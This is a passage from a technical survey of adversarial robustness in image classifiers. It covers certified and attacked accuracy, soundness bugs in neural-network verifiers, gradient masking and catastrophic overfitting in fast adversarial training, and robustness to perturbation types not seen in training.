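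| Images and ε | Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Attacks and bounds | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Attacks and bounds | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
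| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | Attacks and bounds | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

(The rows for attacks and bounds are averages over six training runs. The certified figures for adversarial training cover only the first 500 test images.)

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network trained partly on bounds loses 23 points of ordinary accuracy, but the upper and lower limits on its robust accuracy are less than 1.5 points apart. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy could be almost anything up to 41.62%.

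I expect that the adversarially trained network is the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove it. It would be less robust only if AutoAttack had overstated its robust accuracy by more than five points. The errors that exact solvers and BaB-Attack have found on adversarially trained networks are all below one point, though those networks were smaller and the results don't rule out larger errors.

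The gap is wider for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where the best certified accuracy is 40.39% in Melis and colleagues' comparison and the best accuracy under attack is 73.71% on RobustBench. De Palma notes that architectures that limit how fast the outputs can change do better than ReLU networks at this ε. The RobustBench models are also far larger than the seven-layer networks in De Palma's tests, so the 33-point gap reflects model size as well as the accuracy lost by requiring a guarantee.

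Verifiers have improved much since 2017, but network size still limits them. In VNN-COMP 2025, the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 129 of 200 cases on CIFAR-100 residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. On vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, it settled 125 of 200. It also settled all 18 cases on an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but some of those cases let the attacker change only one pixel.

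### When a proof fails

A certified accuracy is a true lower limit only if the verifier works correctly. An adversarial example is easy to check, but most verifiers don't produce equally checkable evidence that an image is safe.

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers on their planted examples, and three reported vulnerable inputs as safe. Two of these, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image with its mean. They agreed on a false result because they shared a software library, which computed wrong bounds without warning when neighbouring patches overlapped or had gaps between them. The library's developers have since fixed the mistake.

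The third was the 2023 version of Marabou, which classified 90% of the planted cases as safe on one vision transformer and all of them on another. In that year's VNN-COMP, it had reported proofs for every case in a vision-transformer benchmark, and no competitor produced a counterexample, so the results alone gave no reason to doubt it. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

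VNN-COMP 2025 included 50 SoundnessBench cases, all with adversarial examples. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found an adversarial example in every case. NeuralSAT found adversarial examples in 30 cases and incorrectly labeled 12 as safe. CORA found none and incorrectly labeled 18 cases as safe.

The scoring of those 30 false proofs depended on how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Under the strict rule, a counterexample counted only if it still caused a mistake when the organisers reran it on their own machine. The false proofs therefore counted as correct, and NeuralSAT and CORA scored 420 and 180 points. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the same answers scored −1,500 and −2,700.

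The same rule changed the ranking on CIFAR-100. NNV, a verifier that can also use a method with only probabilistic guarantees, came first with 190 proofs under the strict rule. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV came last.

Kaulen and colleagues added the tolerance because some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. Computers round the result of each operation, and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for instance, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because rounding drops the 1. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives 1. Such differences are normally tiny, but they can change the label when two classes have almost equal scores.

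Rounding can undermine a proof in the same way. Suppose a verifier proves, in exact arithmetic, that the correct class always leads by at least 0.0000001. If rounding in the deployed program can shift the scores by 0.000001, the program may still choose the wrong class for some allowed input, even though the proof is correct for the mathematical function. A verifier can guard against this by requiring a larger lead or by widening its bounds to cover rounding errors, as PyRAT's developers say their verifier does. The allowance has to fit the hardware and number format the network will use.

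## Networks that learn to mislead their training attack

Zhou and colleagues needed a specially designed objective to hide adversarial examples from PGD. Ordinary adversarial training can hide them by accident, especially if the attack used in training is weak. Training changes the loss surface so that the gradients lead the attack away from the adversarial examples, which are still there. Researchers call this gradient masking. The network then fails when a different attack searches the same perturbation set it was trained on.

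### Single-step training on ImageNet

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) mostly used one-step attacks because training with PGD on ImageNet took a great deal of computation at the time. The main attack was a variant of FGSM that moves every pixel in the direction that makes the network's least likely class more probable. With ε set to 16 of 255 levels, the largest value used in training, this attack reduced a normally trained network's accuracy to 29.5% and the adversarially trained network's to 73.9%. The adversarially trained network scored 77.6% on unaltered images, so it seemed almost unaffected by the attack. But when the same attack took 20 small steps, its accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the normal network.

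The network trained with FGSM classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on ε, so the attack was making the images easier to classify.

Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, following a simple rule that a network can learn to recognise. In the logistic regression model that separates 3s from 7s, for instance, FGSM subtracts from every 7 the same pattern that it adds to every 3. A network that detects the pattern can infer the label from it without using the digit itself. The effect disappeared with attacks that didn't use the true label and with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are less predictable. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against using FGSM with the true label to test a network.

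Leaked labels may not fully explain this effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it even with attacks that do not use the true label. For small ε, the gradients at the original and altered images were slightly negatively correlated, so a step meant to raise the loss could lower it.

### Two ways to reach a low loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why single-step training permits this. For a sufficiently flexible network, the training objective has at least two very different global minima:

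- The network is robust, so the loss is low at the FGSM point and everywhere else in the ball.
- The loss is low at the FGSM point but much higher elsewhere, because a straight-line approximation no longer fits the loss surface.

Suppose an attacker may change one pixel by up to 8 levels, and the wrong class's lead is d − 5, where d is the change. The slope at d = 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to d = 8, where the wrong class leads by 3. Training could remove this failure by lowering the wrong class's lead for all positive d. Alternatively, it could add a ripple less than one level wide around d = 0 that reverses the slope there. FGSM would then jump to d = −8, where the correct class leads by 13 and the loss is close to zero, although changes of 6, 7 or 8 levels would still fool the network.

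Tramèr and colleagues found signs of such curvature in Kurakin's network. The single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on a normal Inception v3 network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger than the normal network's, so its loss surface had not become flat.

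They then computed single-step perturbations on one network and applied them to another. These are the resulting error rates at ε = 16/256:

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Errors of normal Inception v3 | Errors of adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Normal Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Normal Inception ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% |

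Perturbations computed on a different network fooled the adversarially trained network more often than perturbations computed from its own gradients. A white-box attacker could have used those stronger perturbations too, so the white-box search must have missed them. Training had made the attack itself worse, and the perturbations it found on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on the normal Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the normal Inception v3.

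A simple way around the ripple is to take a small random step before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues found that this attack beat FGSM on networks with and without adversarial training. As a defence, they proposed ensemble adversarial training, which also trains on perturbations computed on other, fixed networks. The network in training cannot weaken those perturbations by changing its own gradients. Their guarantee covers only future black-box attackers who are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training.

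### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks given single-step training on CIFAR-10 often gain real robustness at first, then lose it within a few epochs (passes through the training data). In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises while accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reproduced the collapse with plain FGSM training at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under the same attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. After that, the training attack had almost no effect, so the network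 was in practice learning from harmless images.

A weak test would not have revealed the collapse, because accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the network was failing against the ten-step version.

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) credits Wong, Rice and Kolter with showing in 2020 that starting the training attack from a random point prevents the collapse at moderate ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found, also in 2020, that a random start was not enough for larger perturbations. Their method, gradient alignment, penalises a network if its gradient changes direction within the perturbation ball.

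Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a thesis dated December 2025, compares these methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. (The results first appeared in a 2023 conference paper.)

| Training attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 43.17% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 11.0 |
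| FGSM, larger random start | 44.43% | 30.32% | 19.06% | 11.0 |
| FGSM, gradient alignment | 44.82% | 30.05% | 19.60% | 36.1 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 42.97% | 28.63% | 18.52% | 16.4 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% | 59.1 |

Each column is for a different network, tested at the ε used to train it. Accuracy on unaltered images changes from column to column, which could not happen if the same network were being tested at different radii. The 0.00% at 12/255 is therefore the accuracy of a network trained at that radius, not one trained at 8/255 and tested on larger perturbations.

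Random-start FGSM training can also fail at a radius of 8/255. On a larger network, WideResNet-34, it ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD at that radius. On CIFAR-100, it averaged 7.98% accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.91 points, so apparently some runs collapsed and others didn't.

Published figures for the same method can also differ because researchers test different versions of the network. Lin tests the final one. The *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), from which Pan takes the figures for earlier methods, keeps the version that scored best under ten-step PGD on validation images. With this selection, plain FGSM training at 8/255 scores 37.28% under AutoAttack, whereas Lin's final networks score 0.00% even under PGD. Keeping an earlier version preserves a usable network but does not prevent the collapse, and it works only if the validation attack is stronger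 than the training attack.

### Explanations and remedies

Lin offers two explanations. The first concerns training images on which the attack step lowers the loss. A few such images exist before the collapse, and training on them distorts the loss surface further, which creates more. Their number rose 19-fold in the epoch of the collapse and reached 66 times its earlier level in the next. Leaving them out of training only delayed the collapse, but penalising them prevented it in Lin's experiments.

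That remedy has not always worked. In benchmark results that Pan reports, one version of it averaged 8.74% on TinyImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points. Another fast method, NuAT, scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where ordinary PGD training scored 21.44%.

Lin's second explanation is that the network comes to rely on a shortcut that defeats only single-step attacks and depends on large weights in the early layers. Removing the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network lowered its accuracy under FGSM by 22 points, which suggests that the shortcut does depend on them. Accuracy under PGD recovered only to 2.65%, so the network had little real robustness without the shortcut.

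*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training data that later triggers a chosen answer. In this comparison the FGSM perturbation is the trigger, which is close to what Kurakin and colleagues said about label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points out that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. That loss could be a cause or an effect of the collapse.

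Pan explains the collapse by the optimiser's behaviour. Many training programs also keep a running average of the network's weights, and on Pan's network this average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan measured training loss and accuracy under PGD along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The loss varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy fell by 69–77% of its value. The objective therefore gave the optimiser almost no push into the collapse or back out of it. This changes the account of the two minima, because the optimiser may drift into the bad one rather than be pulled there by the objective.

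Pan's remedy replaces the weights with their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. It also needs a modified training loss, because with plain FGSM training the averaged weights eventually collapse too. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs with the modified loss alone collapsed, but none of the four that also reset the weights did. Those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about level with the best PGD training in the comparison (50.49%).

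Pan notes that four runs are too few to rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The results are also sensitive to the threshold. In one run, a threshold of 10 points took effect an epoch too late and left 7.94%.

De Palma and colleagues add a sound bound to single-step training. Their loss multiplies a power of the loss under attack by a power of the loss from interval bounds:

(loss under attack)^(1−α) × (loss from bounds)^α

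A network can lower the first factor by misleading the attack, but it can't lower the second that way, because the bound covers the whole perturbation set and doesn't rely on a search. With suitable tuning, this method prevented the collapse, and in some settings it matched or beat training with five-step PGD. It is probably the most principled of these remedies, though a small α leaves the bound far too loose to prove anything by itself.

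### Multi-step training is safer but not immune

An attack with many steps is harder to mislead because it computes a new gradient after leaving the original point. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the FGSM and PGD losses stay close throughout PGD training but diverge during single-step training. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven-step PGD, AutoAttack lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points more than 20-step PGD does. The gap would be far larger if the network had learned to mislead its training attack. Still, *SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting as more common in single-step training, not as exclusive to it.

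The clearest case of masking with a multi-step attack involves TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. Its loss has two parts:

cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first part rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second part, weighted by β, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the attacker alters the image.

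Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with a ten-step attack at ε = 8/255. Two runs with identical settings and different random seeds gave these accuracies:

| Run | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

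Someone choosing between the networks by PGD accuracy would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust. The same problem arises within a single training run if the program saves the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy.

Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under the Square Attack, which uses no gradients. All ten runs were unstable with β = 1, seven of ten with β = 3, and none with β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more likely. On CIFAR-10 only one run in 18 was unstable, so these results cast little doubt on TRADES networks for that dataset.

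They suspect the second part of the loss, where the attack pushes two sets of outputs apart and training pulls them back together, without using the correct label. This resembles logit pairing, the defence against which Mosbach and colleagues needed thousands of restarts. In some epochs, training accuracy was higher on attacked images than on unaltered ones, as happens with label leaking.

Some unstable runs recovered on their own, apparently after a difficult batch caused a large change in the weights. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the first ten batches of an epoch whenever a measure of masking rose too high. The average gap between PGD and AutoAttack fell from 14.7 points to 4.5, which is about the same as the gap in regular runs.

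### Zero gradients without any defence

Gradients can also mislead an attack even if the network was trained without one. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is easy, and some networks became extremely confident.

For one image, a network gave the correct class a score of 49.2 and the wrong class a score of −48.6. These scores give the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer returned exactly 0, which made the gradient zero at every pixel. Croce and Hein had found the same problem in a published defence, but these networks had no defence.

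One network kept 100% accuracy against APGD with the cross-entropy loss at ε = 255/255. At that ε, an attacker can replace a filled bubble with an empty one, so the network's true accuracy under attack must be 0%. APGD did reduce accuracy to 0% when it used the difference between the two scores instead of the cross-entropy loss.

### Warning signs

Many of the signs of gradient masking have the same logic. An attacker with more options does worse than one with fewer, which could never happen if both searched perfectly:

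- Accuracy is higher on attacked images than on unaltered ones. The attacker could have left the image alone.
- Accuracy rises as ε grows, or stays above zero when ε allows any image at all. On a harder version of the ballot data, one network's accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, as with Tramèr's borrowed perturbations and the Square Attack on TRADES.

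A large difference in a network's accuracy under FGSM and PGD, or under a few attack steps and many, is also reason for suspicion. It is weaker evidence, though, because a longer search normally finds more adversarial examples even when the network's gradients are well behaved.

Li and colleagues also use a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which examines the point where an attack stopped. If x is the original image, x′ the end point and g the gradient there, then

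FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes, and the last term is the sum of each pixel's change times its slope. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise inside the ball if the slopes stayed the same. For a single pixel with ε = 8 and a slope of 2 that the attack has raised by 3, FOSC is 16 − 6 = 10, because the pixel could still rise 5 levels and each level would add 2 to the loss. A value near zero normally means the attack has converged. In the unstable TRADES runs, FOSC jumped sharply while PGD accuracy barely changed.

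But FOSC is also zero when g is zero, so the ballot networks on which PGD could not move at all would get a perfect score.

Comparing attacks can also fail, because a discrepancy appears only if at least one of the attacks succeeds. On most of the inputs that Zhou and colleagues planted, AutoAttack's gradient attacks and its Square Attack all failed, so comparing them would have revealed nothing. Even a single check can work on one set of images and fail on another. In one of Pan's runs, PGD accuracy stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared, and Pan knows of no validation measure that detects this.

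Gradients can also mislead an attack even when they are neither zero nor erratic. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes imbalanced gradients, where one term of the attack's loss dominates and pulls the search in a poor direction. Talluri reports that an attack designed for this problem outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

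## Tests with perturbations not used in training

The networks in the last section failed inside the perturbation set they had trained on. An attacker may also make changes from outside that set. To test a network against such changes, researchers train it on one perturbation set, fix its weights, and attack it with changes from another. Comparing its accuracy under the new attack with that of an undefended network and that of a network trained on the new attack helps interpret the result. If the tested network scores no better than the undefended one, its robustness has not transferred.

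### Norms and the sets they define

Most perturbation sets limit a norm, a single number that measures the size of the whole change. Suppose an image has four pixels and the attacker changes them by 0.3, −0.4, 0 and 0.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, here 0.4.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7.
- The ℓ0 "norm" is the number of changed pixels, 2. (Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, but papers treat it as one.)

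With 784 pixels, as in MNIST, these limits allow very different changes:

| Limit | Pixels it can turn from black to white | Change per pixel if spread evenly over all 784 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ = 0.3 | none | 0.3 |
| ℓ2 = 2 | 4 | 0.071 |
| ℓ1 = 10 | 10 | 0.013 |
| ℓ0 = 12 | 12 | not allowed |

An ℓ2 attacker who turns four black pixels white exceeds the ℓ∞ limit by 0.7 at each pixel, which puts the new image a Euclidean distance of 1.4 from the nearest point of the ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ1 attacker who does the same to ten pixels produces an image 2.2 from the ball. The ℓ∞ ball also extends far beyond the other two sets, with corners 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 from the original image, over four times the ℓ2 limit.

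The size of a perturbation matters as much as the norm. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.3 would lie entirely inside the ℓ∞ ball, because no single pixel could change by more than 0.3, so perfect transfer at that size would be trivial. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) recommends testing a wide range of perturbation types and sizes, and reports that training against one type can reduce robustness to another.

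### An ℓ∞-trained network under other norms

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tested MadryLab's MNIST network, which had trained only on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. For each norm, they ran many attacks and kept the smallest successful change to each image. The table gives the median of these changes, followed by the accuracy at the stated limit:

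| Limit | Undefended network | MadryLab's network |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ = 0.3 | 0.08; 0% | 0.34; 88% |
| ℓ2 = 1.5 | 1.1; 8% | 1.4; 35% |
| ℓ0 = 12 pixels | 9 pixels; 19% | 4 pixels; 0% |

Adversarial training made the median ℓ∞ change needed to fool the network about four times as large, and the median ℓ2 change slightly larger. It made the network less robust under ℓ0, where changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half the images, compared with nine for the undefended network.

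The ℓ2 result depended heavily on the attack. Three attacks that follow the network's gradients left its accuracy between 88% and 96%, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, reduced it to 37%. This attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Mądry and colleagues had reported that fooling their network took a median ℓ2 change of more than 5, but the Boundary Attack needed only 1.4.

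Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found the reason in the first layer of a similar network. Training had produced threshold filters of the form

ReLU(α · (x − ε))

with α above zero. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, and an ℓ∞ attacker can raise them only to ε, so these filters stay off. An ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels well past ε and switch the filters on. But the slope is zero until a pixel passes ε, so PGD gets no hint that going further would help, as on the flat stretch in the interval attack's worked example. A network can therefore have usable gradients inside its training set and masked gradients just outside it.

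Thresholding does not require adversarial training. Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary network on images with every pixel rounded to black or white. It kept 64% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and the median ℓ∞ change needed to fool it was 0.34, the same as for MadryLab's network. Much of the ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST may therefore come from thresholding, which suits one norm and one unusually simple dataset.

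### Larger ε

The medians also show that robustness can drop sharply just beyond the training radius. MadryLab's network had 88% accuracy at ε = 0.3, but its median of 0.34 means that accuracy fell to 50% when ε rose by about an eighth. Another model by Schott and colleagues, which classifies an image by how well a learned model of each digit can reproduce it, scored only 77% at 0.3. It would have been clearly ahead at 0.35, so the ranking of the two models depended on the choice of ε.

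On CIFAR-10 the decline is more gradual. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same type of network at several values of ε and tested each one at all of them with 20-step PGD:

| Training ε | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
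| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Against attacks at 8/255, a network trained at 1/255 is less than half as accurate as one trained at 8/255, though still far more accurate than an undefended network. Training at the largest ε as a precaution also has a drawback. The 8/255 network stays robust at 1/255, because the smaller balls lie inside the larger one, but it misclassifies more unaltered images and ends up 6.5 points behind the network trained at 1/255.

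Hou and Liu propose a single network that takes ε as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal features. On CIFAR-10 it scored 93.85% on unaltered images and 45.16% at 8/255. With a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, the method scored only 21.82% at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for a network trained only for that ε. The defender must also choose ε without knowing what the attacker will do, although Hou and Liu report that the method tolerates a mismatch. A simpler option is to draw ε at random while training an ordinary network. Compared with training at a fixed ε of 8/255, this raised average accuracy over the five columns from 69.79% to 71.23% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 by about four points.

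### Rotations, fog and warping

A small rotation moves many edges in a picture, so it can change individual pixels by far more than ε while a person barely notices. Tramèr and Boneh rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to three pixels. Their attack tried every combination in a list and didn't use gradients, so gradient masking could not have affected the result. Training against either this attack or an ℓ∞ attack gave almost no robustness to the other. Under rotations and shifts, an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 5.9% accuracy, one trained on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 kept about 9%, and one trained on rotations and shifts kept about 83%. That last network had 0.0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack.

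Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, extended this kind of test to changes that no simple norm on the pixels describes. Each of their attacks is a differentiable function A that combines an image x with hidden settings δ:

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the snow attack, δ sets the brightness of individual snowflakes. In the elastic attack, it sets how far each part of the picture moves. Another attack changes the picture's compressed JPEG form, and others overlay wood-like rings or coloured polygons. PGD searches over δ instead of over pixels, so the search method is the same as in ordinary adversarial training and only the perturbation set is new. Under the rules, the defender cannot train on any of the test attacks.

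*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* exists in two versions with different benchmarks. The earlier version uses a 100-class subset of ImageNet and compares each network's accuracy under an attack with that of networks trained on that attack. A score of 100 means equal accuracy. The main score is the average over six attacks: ℓ1, elastic warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise (a pattern of small striped patches). An undefended network scored 14.0.

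| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ score | Average over six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training with larger ℓ∞ changes improved the network's score against ℓ∞ attacks but worsened it against every other attack. Someone who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have preferred ε = 16 to ε = 8 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255). Training on ℓ2 changes transferred better and raised the score against every attack except fog.

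The revised version has 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and runs eight on the full ImageNet dataset. Its main measure is the average accuracy over those eight, at strengths that a study with human viewers checked for leaving the content recognisable. The last column below gives accuracy under whichever of the eight attacks hurt the network most:

| Network and training | Unaltered | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Average of eight | Lowest of eight |
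|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline based on these results, but its lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack, against which the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 scored 39.7% and the ℓ∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the two models averaged 10.2% and 10.4%, respectively.

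DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, had the best average score. ViT-base, an adversarially trained transformer, had a similar average but was weak against different attackers. DINOv2 scored 46.2% against coloured polygons and 14.3% against JPEG changes, while ViT-base scored 8.1% and 52.6% respectively.

### Training on several sets at once

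The obvious response is to train on every perturbation set that seems likely. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing so. Both run a separate attack for each set. The first averages the losses:

(1/n) · Σᵢ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The second trains only on whichever of the n altered images has the highest loss. If the attacks were exact, this would minimise the worst-case loss over the union of the sets, which is the relevant objective against an attacker who can choose the type of change for each image.

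Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combine the sets within a single attack instead. Their method, multi steepest descent, repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point, and from it the best small step under each norm.
2. Take each step separately and project the result onto that norm's own ball.
3. Keep whichever result has the highest loss and continue from there.

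For a gradient of (3, −4, 0) and a step size of 0.1, the ℓ∞ step is (0.1, −0.1, 0), the ℓ2 step is (0.06, −0.08, 0) and the ℓ1 step is (0, −0.1, 0). The pure ℓ1 step makes slow progress because it changes only one pixel, so both papers use a version that changes several at once. All the candidate steps are computed from the same gradient. This search can begin with ℓ∞ steps and switch to ℓ1 when that raises the loss more, whereas a separate run for each set stays inside that set's ball.

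These are their results on CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. An image counts as correct in the last column only if every attack failed on it.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Highest loss | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
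| Average loss | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with ℓ∞ training, multi steepest descent tripled accuracy against an attacker free to choose the type of perturbation, but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points against ℓ∞ attacks and by 2.2 points on unaltered images. This tradeoff is worthwhile unless the attacker is confined to ℓ∞ perturbations.

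MNIST was harder. Multi steepest descent reached 58.4% accuracy against all attacks, the highest-loss method 42.1% and the average-loss method 34.9%. Nearly all of Maini and colleagues' networks kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks, and most of the further drop in accuracy came from one attack that doesn't use gradients. Tramèr and Boneh had found that networks trained on several norms also learn threshold filters, which stop the ℓ∞ attack and mask the gradients for ℓ1 and ℓ2. The highest-loss method is especially vulnerable to this masking because, if it makes the ℓ1 attack fail during training, the image that attack produces rarely has the highest loss, so the network rarely trains on it.

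Even where the gradients work, a network trained on several sets usually has an error rate 5–10 percentage points higher than networks trained on each set separately. Tramèr and Boneh also prove that some conflict between perturbation types is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. Their methods require computation proportional to the number of sets, and adding a set may improve robustness very little. In the earlier version of the unforeseen-attack benchmark, training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 took twice as much computation as training on ℓ2 alone and raised the average score from 50.7 to 50.9.

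A list of sets also leaves out their mixtures. Tramèr and Boneh built an attacker who spends part of the budget on each type, for example rotating an image by up to 15° and then changing each pixel by up to half the usual ε. Neither change uses its full allowance, but their combination lies outside both sets. On networks trained with the highest-loss method, accuracy was:

| Dataset and sets | Either type | Mixtures |
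|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

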